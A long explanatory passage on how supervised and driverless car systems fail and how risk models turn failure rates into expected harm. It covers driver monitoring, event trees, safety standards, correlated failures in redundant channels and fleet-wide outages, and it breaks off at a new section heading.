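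The crash resembles one in Fullerton, California, in June 2024, when a Tesla hit a police car parked at the scene of another crash, where there were flares on the road. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024) reports that the driver admitted using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode. Police did not confirm whether the mode was Autopilot or FSD.

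### What driver monitoring can catch

*Driver monitoring* checks whether the driver is paying attention and issues warnings if not. Older Teslas mainly measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and Nordhoff's interviewees found that check easy to get around. It also produced false alarms. Users quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said the car warned them to hold the wheel when they already were, and sometimes switched the automation off. Repeated false warnings may teach drivers to ignore real ones.

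Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. This should catch more inattention than a sensor in the steering wheel. But Digital Trends notes that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera check does not work if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia, with two children in the car. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. The videos show that monitoring can fail, but we can't tell from them how many other drivers it woke up.

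Regulators have questioned one attempt to improve monitoring. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot's safeguards did not do enough to prevent misuse. The update made visual warnings more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. The recall concerned Autopilot, so its result does not directly apply to FSD.

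Even a perfect camera would catch only some of the causes of missed failures. Let d be the chance that the driver is inattentive when a failure occurs, and s the chance that an attentive driver still acts too late. If inattentive drivers miss every failure, the overall share missed is

m = d + (1 − d)s.

With d = 5% and s = 2%, drivers miss 6.9% of failures. Monitoring that eliminated all inattention would reduce this only to 2%, because attentive drivers would still sometimes run out of time.

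A camera also can't detect some kinds of inattention. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that drivers' minds tend to wander when the task is monotonous, and they then need time to regain awareness of the situation. The drivers in Leeds looked at the hazards on time, so a camera would have rated them as attentive, but they still acted later than when driving manually.

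### Can supervised driving still be safer than manual driving?

People who drive manually also look at their phones and fall asleep. If the driver in Fairfield had dozed off in a car without automation, he would probably have crashed too, perhaps sooner. But automation may make people more willing to drive when they are tired or to look away for longer.

Supervised driving is safer than manual driving if uncaught failures cause fewer crashes than the same drivers' mistakes would. This can be true even when a better version of the software is more dangerous than its predecessor. In the earlier example, the newer system has an uncaught failure every 50,000 miles. If its owners would make an equally dangerous mistake every 30,000 miles when driving themselves, they are still safer using it.

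The best published evidence for a benefit is Tesla's comparison with its own manually driven cars. Across all roads, FSD's advantage of about 1.8 times could have come entirely from people using it on easier roads, such as highways. Nebot and Berrio Perez discuss figures that exclude highway driving, so highway use can't explain the advantage there. In those figures, Teslas on FSD travelled about 5.1 million miles per major collision, 1.7 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Drivers may still choose FSD for simpler streets and better weather, and take over before difficult junctions, so Nebot and Berrio Perez call the figures indicative rather than definitive. A few shocking crashes are also too little evidence to dismiss these figures or conclude that supervision does not work.

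Automation can also help without turning the driver into a supervisor. In automatic emergency braking, the person drives while the software monitors the road and brakes if a collision is close. Boredom doesn't affect the software's monitoring as it can a person's. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study in which this technology, combined with collision warnings, reduced rear-end crashes by about 50% and rear-end crashes with injuries by 56%.

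### How remote assistance differs

Driverless cars can get help from remote assistants, whose job differs from a supervising driver's. A Waymo car sends an assistant a question when it is uncertain, often after it has stopped or slowed down. The assistant may therefore have more time to respond than a supervising driver has at a red light, but can only help with problems that the car has detected. If the car mistakes a red light for a green one with high confidence, nothing prompts it to send a question.

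Suppose a car requests help before 40% of the failures it would otherwise have, and the remote assistant answers correctly 95% of the time. Remote assistance then prevents 38% of failures. A supervising driver who misses 5% of failures prevents the other 95%, including many that the car did not detect. A remote assistant can also introduce an error by giving a wrong answer to a car that would otherwise have kept waiting, as may have happened with the school bus in Austin.

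Some remote work is closer to supervision. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla's robotaxi pilot had remote operators who could watch the cars and potentially intervene. An operator who has to spot a silent failure on a screen has the same attention problems as a driver, and the video link adds a delay.

Waymo's crash record already reflects the errors its remote assistants prevented and any they caused, so a model that starts from that record should not reduce the failure rate again for remote help. A model of FSD that starts from the software's own failure rate does have to account for the supervising driver. It should use the share of software errors the driver fails to catch, which changes as the software improves.

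## How does a risk model turn a failure rate into expected harm?

A risk model multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by the chance that it hurts someone, and accounts for how serious the injury is. The modeller first has to decide which failures to give a rate. The main safety standards for cars treat a broken chip very differently from a misread traffic light.

### What the standards put a number on

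ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctions. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could prevent it. For grade D, the strictest, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a target of 10 random hardware failures per billion hours (10^(−8) per hour).

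Software has no such target. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the standard's principle that the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable if engineers develop the software rigorously enough. The standard sets out 83 software methods for this purpose.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a problem for automated cars. It describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams and lets the driver look away until alerted to take over. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers will fix every error they find. But if a car must detect pedestrians within 50 metres, enough testing will always turn up cases in which it fails. Engineers can make such cases rarer, but the standard has no good way to handle a failure rate that stays above zero,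 except for random hardware failures.

ISO 21448 covers hazards from a car that works as designed but not well enough, such as one whose camera can't read a signal in low sun. A company using the standard sets an *acceptance criterion*, which defines how much residual risk is reasonable. It then sets a *validation target*, a test result that would show the car meets the criterion. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) find in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard does not require numbers for either step, so a company can assess every risk in words.

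Analysts can also drop a hazard early if people can generally control it. Putze and colleagues point out that "generally" still leaves some chance of harm. This matters most for supervised cars. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that can be allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct a gentle drift. The same assumption would be much harder to defend for a red light, where the driver may have less than two seconds to act.

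ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning and focuses more on training data and development tools. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for each learned component. In their view, none of the three standards explains how to do that for a car without a supervising driver.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, whereas companies using ISO 26262 usually check one hazard at a time. Suppose a car has 20 hazards, and each causes injuries at a tenth of a human driver's total rate. Each may look acceptable alone, but together they cause injuries at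 twice the human driver's rate.

### What a hardware-only model leaves out

A model that includes only hardware failure rates sets the rate of most basic errors to zero. Suppose a car averages 20 mph in a city, meets one red light per mile and fails to stop at one in 100,000. It then runs a red light 2 × 10^(−4) times per hour, which is 20,000 times the strictest target for hardware failures. Most of these errors will be harmless, but even if only 1% hurt someone, injuries would still be 200 times as frequent as the target allows hardware failures to be.

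In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) expect hardware errors at a rate of about 10^(−7) to 10^(−8). They consider these errors less important than all other sources of error, including badly trained perception networks.

BMW's framework assigns rates to errors in perception and control. It relies on the development process to keep ordinary software faults rare, because Werling and colleagues know of no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. The framework could therefore still omit some basic errors. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a feature that moved the car to clear the road, so a model with rates only for perception errors would probably have left it out. A modeller can add a rate for undiscovered faults based on how often unexpected faults appeared in earlier releases, which would be a crude estimate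 but better than assuming a rate of zero.

### An event tree for a red light

An *event tree* starts with a failure and follows what could happen next, with a probability at each branch. A driverless car that fails to stop at a red light causes harm only if there is crossing traffic, neither vehicle avoids a crash, and the crash is severe enough to injure someone. The probabilities in this example are invented.

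| Event | Chance, given the previous event | Expected number per million red lights |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs the red light | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Crossing traffic is present | 10% | 1 |
| Neither vehicle avoids the crash | 30% | 0.3 |
| The crash injures someone | 40% | 0.12 |

As a single calculation, this is

10^(−5) × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^(−7),

or 0.12 injury crashes per million red lights. A fleet that meets 100,000 red lights a day would run one a day and have about 4.4 injury crashes a year.

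To calculate expected harm, the model also needs the severity of the injury crashes. If 2% of them were fatal, the fleet would have a fatal crash from this error about once every 11 years. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a common method that uses statistics from past crashes to estimate severity from how much a collision changes a vehicle's velocity. A model of a supervised car needs one more branch near the start, for the chance that the driver misses the failure.

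The same approach can help engineers decide whether a fix is worth its side effects. Suppose an update halves red-light failures, which prevents 0.06 injury crashes per million red lights, but makes the car brake hard at one green light in 10,000. If another vehicle is close behind 10% of the time, hits the car in 2% of those cases and injures someone in 10% of the collisions, the false braking causes 0.02 injury crashes per million green lights. For a car that meets equal numbers of red and green lights, the update is worthwhile, but it would not be if the car braked falsely at more than three green lights in 10,000.

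### Which input matters most

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so a useful model uses a range for each. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others keep their original values.

| Input | Range | Injury crashes per million red lights |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.012 to 1.2 |
| Crossing traffic present | 5% to 20% | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Crash not avoided | 15% to 60% | 0.06 to 0.24 |
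| Injury in a crash | 25% to 64% | 0.075 to 0.19 |

The failure rate matters most because it is the input we know least about. The result ranges from 0.002 injury crashes per million red lights, if every input is at the low end of its range, to 7.7, if every input is at the high end. Those extremes are unlikely, since all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction.

We get a more realistic spread if we treat each range as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. If the inputs vary independently, the result has a median of 0.12 and a 90% range from 0.009 to 1.5. The failure rate accounts for 82% of the variance in the logarithm of the result.

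The mean of this distribution is 0.40, more than three times the median, because a few very bad possibilities raise it. Since expected harm is a mean, a modeller who enters only a best guess for each input will underestimate it when the uncertainty is this large, even if every guess is reasonable.

If the company measured the failure rate to within 20%, the 90% range would shrink to between 0.04 and 0.36. The presence of crossing traffic and the chance of avoiding a crash would then be the main sources of uncertainty, so measuring the failure rate more precisely would narrow the range only slightly.

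### Branches that depend on each other

Multiplying average probabilities can give the wrong answer if the same circumstances affect more than one of them. Suppose 80% of red-light failures happen just after the light changes, and 20% happen when it has been red for a while. Crossing traffic is present in 2.5% of the early failures and 40% of the late ones, which averages 10%. When engineers simulate a crossing car in every failure, the vehicles collide in 20% of the early cases and 70% of the late ones, which averages 30%. Multiplying the two averages predicts a collision in 3% of failures, but calculating the early and late cases separately and adding them gives 6%.

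These averages are the same as in the original tree, but the share of failures that end in a crash is now

(0.8 × 0.025 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.06,

twice the 0.03 we get by multiplying the averages. The late failures cause 93% of the crashes even though they are only a fifth of all failures. A company that counted red-light violations without recording how long the light had been red would miss this.

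Werling and colleagues recommend splitting such a scenario into smaller ones or, if that is impossible, using cautious estimates. The split matters for Teslas that reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove on, because those failures belong in the late group.

### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

Engineers can also run the event tree in reverse to find out how reliable the car has to be. If the acceptance criterion is 0.05 injury crashes per million red lights, the highest acceptable failure rate is

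(5 × 10^(−8)) / (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 4.2 × 10^(−6),

or about one failure in 240,000 red lights. By the rule of three, the car can demonstrate this with 95% confidence by stopping at about 720,000 red lights without a failure. If the engineers waited for injury crashes instead, they would need 60 million red lights without one.

ISO 21448 gives a formula of this kind in an annex. Putze and colleagues find three faults in it. Its probabilities leave out some of the conditions they depend on, as in the example of early and late failures. The formula also covers only one kind of dangerous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury. Finally, it uses field data for the later probabilities, as if they did not depend on the car being tested. A taxi fleet that often drives downtown at rush hour will meet more crossing traffic than one that avoids it, so its engineers can't simply reuse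 the 10%.

The shorter test is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the other branches. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce road testing under ISO 21448. It found several promising ones, but all had important gaps, and none could replace road tests completely.

Werling and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. They assume that a car meets this situation once every 50 hours, that it always crashes if it doesn't react, and that 10% of the crashes are fatal. To keep fatal crashes below one in a billion hours, the car can fail in at most one in two million encounters. They estimate that direct testing would take about two million encounters without a failure, although the rule of three would require six million. They propose meeting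 the target with several sensors that check one another, which works only if the sensors rarely fail together.

Sometimes the calculated risk is low enough to accept. In another of their examples, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. Even if the car never reacts, this causes only about six severe injuries in 10 billion hours, so they accept the risk. If a hazard is too dangerous and the required reliability can't be achieved, they suggest changing the product, for example by removing automatic lane changes. Waymo made a similar choice when it took its cars off freeways.

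### A model of hazards at junctions

Popov and colleagues built a more detailed model, in which a car moves at random among eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at a junction, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres a second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They estimated how often the car moves from one state to another from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. They counted a hazard whenever the driver decelerated at 2 metres per second squared or more.

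When a hazard appears, the car detects it immediately, detects it late or misses it. Even if the car detects the hazard, it may respond badly because of a failure in its *driving policy*, the part that decides what to do. A crash is serious if the car is in a fast state and minor if it is in a slow one. The model calculates the probability of a crash over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving.

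With a perfect driving policy and a one-in-1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard, the probability of a serious crash was about 0.1%, and that of a minor one was 0.12%. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10^(−5), the probabilities were 1.2% for serious crashes and slightly over 2% for minor ones. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. They describe the difference between the two experiments as two orders of magnitude, but for serious crashes it is only a factor of 12. The perception input is also a chance per hazard while the policy input is a rate over time, so comparing the results does not show whether perception or policy matters more.

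The location of a failure mattered too. At high speed, the same chance of overlooking a hazard added more risk between junctions than at them, while at low speed the reverse was true.

When the researchers combined both kinds of failure, the risk depended almost entirely on how the policy responded to hazards it had detected on time. What happened after late detection made almost no difference, which seems to follow from the numbers they chose. The highest failure rate they gave a car after late detection was 10^(−3), apparently per hour. If a hazard lasts four seconds, the car would crash in about one in a million cases of late detection. Perception would matter much more if noticing a braking car too late were assumed to be more dangerous than that.

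The model also fits some red-light errors poorly because it allows crashes only in states that require braking. A car that has stopped at a red light is no longer braking, so the model assigns no crash risk if the car drives off while the light is still red. To include this error, the model would need to represent the signal and the crossing traffic.

Popov and colleagues call reliable estimation of the model's inputs an open question. Seven of the 56 possible moves between states never occurred in their recordings, and another four occurred only one to four times. They think the rate at which hazards turn into crashes may be impossible to measure accurately. They also say that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its crash rate directly, that measurement will be more precise than the model's predictions. They see the model's main use earlier, when engineers have to decide how reliable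 each part of the car must be.

### What counts as an acceptable risk?

A model can estimate that a fleet will have 4.4 injury crashes a year from running red lights, but people have to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The most common test is a *positive risk balance*, meaning the automated car causes less harm than human drivers would. Werling and colleagues apply it separately to three levels of injury, so that fewer minor injuries can't make up for more deaths. They also add a safety factor that requires the car to be safer than human drivers by a set margin.

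*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that a company could set a stricter standard by comparing its cars only with unimpaired drivers, or by aiming for no at-fault crashes. According to Brookings, Koopman has estimated that unimpaired drivers travel about 200 million miles per death, compared with about 75 million for all US drivers in 2022.

A car that makes basic errors at a steady rate can easily pass the test. At one red light per mile, the car in the event tree has 0.12 injury crashes per million miles from running red lights. That is 8% of the human rate for all injury crashes in the IIHS study, so the car could be much safer than people overall even if its fleet ran a red light every day.

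Another test requires the risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable*. A company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. If an update could prevent half of the fleet's 4.4 injury crashes at little cost, the company would have to release it, even if the fleet was already safer than human drivers. This test is better at forcing companies to fix known errors, but it depends on judgements about costs, and the company usually knows much more about its costs than the regulator does.

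The third test is whether the car behaved as a careful driver would have. It comes from the law of negligence, which *Mind the Gaps* (2025) divides into four elements: someone suffered harm, the person who caused it owed them a duty of care, that person breached the duty, and the breach caused the harm. Drivers owe this duty to pedestrians and others nearby, and must drive defensively and anticipate what other people might do.

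The careful-driver test applies to one event at a time, so it needs no failure rate. A car that runs a plainly visible red light and hits a cyclist fails the test, regardless of how the rest of the fleet drove that year. The test is useful for deciding who should pay after a crash, but engineers can't use it to determine how rare an error must be before they release the software. If one careless act were enough to ban a fleet, no large fleet could operate, and human drivers as a group would fail the same standard.

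### Does a good average excuse a careless error?

Koopman and Widen argue that automated cars need more than a lower overall risk than human drivers to be acceptably safe, and they list negligence as one of the problems. A person who has driven for 30 years without a crash can still be negligent the first time they run a red light and injure someone. It is hard to see why a company should be able to use its cars' average safety record as a defence when a person can't use their own.

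Regulators already act on particular behaviours. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA looks for patterns of incidents linked to a defect, and has not historically asked whether the vehicle is safer overall. They cite a recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. This was a deliberate choice to break the law, even if it caused few crashes.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. If automation makes most people safer but puts some in more danger, the average may still be good. ISO 21448 partly addresses this by requiring a company to show, besides meeting the acceptance criteria, that no known scenario creates an unreasonable risk for particular road users.

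The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. About 42,795 people died on US roads in 2022. If automated cars could do 10% of the driving with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, each year of delay would result in about 860 more deaths. On this view, a regulator who keeps a safer fleet off the road because of a few shocking errors is choosing to allow more deaths, though less visible ones.

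The argument against delay depends on the cars being safer. Brookings wrote in July 2024 that their safety advantages were still unproven. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injury crashes on city streets, but not that they reduce deaths. The evidence for supervised systems such as FSD is much weaker, which also weakens the case against delaying them.

The harm from delaying a clearly safer fleet is a reason to let it operate while engineers fix its errors, but it does not justify leaving an error in place when it can be fixed with little disruption. Fixing Waymo's school-bus fault did not require taking thousands of cars off the road, and the company could have accepted the Austin school district's request to stay away during pick-up and drop-off times and still operated for most of the day.

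California's freeway ban is harder to assess because some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now drive themselves. If Waymo's cars are safer than those drivers even with the closed-lane errors, the ban will protect road workers but increase injuries overall. The studies that show Waymo's advantage don't cover driverless freeway trips, so the state can't use them to determine which effect is larger.

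## What changes when backup systems or whole fleets fail together?

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one condition causes several supposedly separate systems to fail together. Low sun can blind two cameras at once, and a faulty update can affect thousands of cars on the same day. Modelling such failures as independent overstates the benefit of a backup and understates how bad a fleet's worst day can be.

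### Why a small overlap matters so much

Suppose a car has two channels, each with its own sensors and software, and it stops if either one detects a red light. Each channel misses one red light in 10,000. If they fail independently, they both miss

(1/10,000) × (1/10,000) = 1 red light in 100 million.

This multiplication works only if a miss by one channel does not make a miss by the other more likely. Reliability engineers often relax that assumption with the *beta-factor model*, in which a share β of each channel's failures is common to both. If each channel misses a share p of red lights, the chance that both miss is

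βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With β = 5%, the two channels together miss about one red light in 200,000, which is 500 times as often as independence predicts. Almost all of that comes from the first term. The second channel is still worth having because it catches 95% of the red lights that the first one misses. But making each channel ten times as reliable would reduce the joint rate only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold under independence.

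Two channels can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some red lights are hard for both. Suppose 1% of red lights are hard, and each channel misses 0.9% of those and one in 100,000 of the rest. Each channel still misses about one in 10,000 overall. Even if the channels fail independently at any particular light, both miss the same light about once in 1.2 million, some 80 times as often as multiplying their average miss rates would predict. Designers hope for the opposite pattern, in which the lights that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, so the two fail together less often than that calculation predicts.

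The driver of a supervised car is also a backup, and low sun can dazzle the driver and the camera at the same time. A model must therefore use the share of actual software failures that drivers miss, which may be higher than the share they would miss if the failures happened at random moments.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Aircraft and railway engineers have long used separately written programs to back each other up. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random tests and compared the results with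 those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, and the researchers rejected independence with great confidence.

Some pairs were much worse than others. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and program 20, from California, failed all of them too. Program 20 got 99.9% of all tests right, but as a backup for program 8 it would have failed every time it was needed.

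The faults came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

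Redundancy still helped on average. The published counts imply that the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been about 0.4. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it.

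### Do neural networks and sensors share errors?

Networks trained on similar data can easily learn the same mistakes. Consistent labelling errors, for example, will probably mislead every network trained on them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that the errors of simple networks processing the same sensor's data are not, in general, weakly correlated. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that networks share fewer errors the more their training methods differ, especially when they learn from different datasets. Two networks that differ only in their random starting points are therefore a weaker backup than two trained on separate data.

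Recent work outside driving shows how much overlapping failures can matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites better results for software written by AI agents, where a vote among three versions reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent.

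A car can stop if any one channel detects a red light, rather than following the majority, but this causes more unnecessary braking.

Different kinds of sensor should fail together less often than two networks reading the same images. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well when direct sun blinds a camera, since radar still measures distance. It can break down when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the car combines it. Poor calibration is also a problem because it shifts the measured positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally.

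### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye relies on differences between sensors in a design it calls "True Redundancy". One channel drives using cameras alone, and the other uses radar and lidar. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues for such a design. Developers traditionally combine all the sensors into one picture of the surroundings, so the sensors overlap but do not form independent systems. With two complete channels, the car can keep driving safely on one if mud covers a lens or a metal plate interferes with the radar.

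Separate channels could also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. By the rule of three, showing that one channel misses no more than one red light in 10,000 takes 30,000 red lights without a miss. Showing directly that the whole car misses no more than one in 100 million takes 300 million without a miss. If the channels are independent, developers can run the shorter test on each channel and multiply the two miss rates.

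But the shorter test can't show that the channels are independent. With a 5% overlap, we would expect only 0.15 joint misses in 30,000 red lights, so there is an 86% chance of seeing none. Ruling out a joint rate above one in 100 million takes a test of 300 million red lights, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion about software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for it to be treated as an axiom.

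Mobileye has also described an arrangement with a primary system, a fallback and a "guardian" that checks the primary system's output. If the guardian rejects that output, the car switches to the fallback. The car makes a mistake only if at least two of the three are wrong in the same situation. If each is wrong once in 10,000 red lights and they are independent, that happens at about three in 100 million red lights. But if 5% of failures are common to all three, the rate returns to one in 200,000, because a third system does not help with a failure it shares.

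The case for treating sensor failures as independent is strongest for solid obstacles. Cameras, radar and lidar detect a stopped truck by different physical means, so they are unlikely to miss it for the same reason. Red lights are harder, because neither radar nor lidar registers the colour of a lamp. The second channel has to get the colour from another camera, which may face the same glare, or from a transmitter on the signal. Two channels may also rely on the same map or pass their results to the same planner. Extra sensors would not have corrected the misplaced priorities that led some of Waymo's cars into closed freeway lanes.

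### The San Francisco blackout

Two cars with the same software and sensors may not differ at all, unlike two channels in one car. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation first, and requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them.

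Early in the blackout, the cars had few problems. The Voice of San Francisco reports that their requests for help overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage disrupted mobile phone networks. The outage thus made more cars need help and may have made help harder to reach.

A small excess of requests can cause very long delays. Suppose remote assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait very little. At 60, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote operators it had for the size of its fleet.

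*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* instead mentions over 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo had only a little over 2,500 cars across all its cities at the time, so the higher figure probably counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

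People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The agency says one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency services hotline 31 times, and at least one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

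Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the queue, although the software was designed to ask for confirmation. Stopping to ask is sensible for one uncertain car, but when hundreds do it together, they can block each other and the people trying to move them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

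Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for help. This removes much of the queue of requests, but wrong information about an outage could affect every car in the region at once.

Fleets can also stop together for internal reasons. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that China then suspended new permits and that Baidu had not yet explained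 the cause.

### How the same average can hide worse days

Consider again the fleet that runs one red light a day on average. If its failures are independent, the Poisson model gives a day with ten or more failures about once every 25,000 years. Now suppose that ordinary failures average one every two days, and that a shared event causes 100 failures at once on one day in 200. The average is still

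0.5 + (100 / 200) = 1 failure a day,

but the fleet now has almost two disastrous days a year. It also has more days without any failure, so it looks better most of the time.

Counts that vary more than the Poisson model predicts are *over-dispersed*. A common way to represent this is to multiply the rate on each day by a random factor that is the same for the whole fleet. If the factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of φ, a fleet with an average of μ failures a day has a variance of

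μ + φμ².

If the factor follows a gamma distribution, the daily counts follow a *negative binomial* distribution. The table compares three fleets that each average one failure a day.

| Model | Days without a failure | Variance of the daily count | Days with ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (Poisson) | 37% | 1 | One in about 25,000 years |
| Shared daily factor, φ = 4 | 67% | 5 | About five a year |
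| Occasional shared event | 60% | About 50 | About two a year |

A larger fleet doesn't remove this variation. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count falls from 100% of the average at one failure a day to 10% at 100 failures a day. With a shared factor of φ = 0.25, the standard deviation is still 51% of the average at 100 failures a day, because the factor raises or lowers failures across all cars at once.

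Shared events also make the average failure rate harder to measure. The fleet with an occasional shared event has an 86% chance of going 30 days without one. An analyst who used data from such a month would probably estimate the failure rate at half its true value. There is a 16% chance that a whole year of data would also contain no shared event and lead to the same underestimate.

A hundred failures in one day can do more harm than one a day for 100 days, although the expected harm would be the same if every failure had the same chance of hurting someone. One tow truck can clear a single stalled car, but dozens of stalled cars can use up the available tow trucks and delay ambulances. Modelers can account for this by running the event tree separately for ordinary days and for shared events, so that the chance and severity of harm can differ.

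### What fixes remove and updates add

A shared fault can be easier to repair than scattered ones, because every car that encounters its trigger repeats it. We can divide the failure rate into three parts. *Repeatable faults* have a recognisable trigger that engineers can find and fix. *Diffuse failures* come from many rare combinations of circumstances, so fixing any one hardly changes the total. The third part is the *new faults* that updates add.

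Let R be the failure rate from repeatable faults, D the rate from diffuse failures, and N the rate that each release adds through new faults. If each release removes a share f of the existing repeatable faults, measured by their failure rate, then

R after the release = (1 − f) × R before it + N.

The total failure rate approaches D + N/f. Suppose R starts at 8 failures per million miles, D is 1, f is 50% and N is 0.5. The total falls from 9 to 5.5 after one release, to 3.75 after two and eventually to about 2. Half of what remains is diffuse, and the other half comes from faults that updates keep adding.

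At that point, removing 80% of repeatable faults with each release instead of 50% would lower the final rate to about 1.6. Halving the new faults would lower it to 1.5. Better testing before a release can therefore lower the rate as much as faster repair afterwards. The diffuse part declines mainly through broader training or better sensors, so a real model would have D fall slowly.

Replaying a recording with small changes, such as a different speed or sun angle, can help engineers classify a failure. The fault is probably repeatable if the software still fails in most versions, while a failure that occurs only in the original recording is more likely to be diffuse. Waymo's recurring school-bus and closed-lane errors could come from incomplete fixes, other faults with the same result or new faults, and each explanation would change a different part of the model.

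### Pooling crashes across cities and software versions

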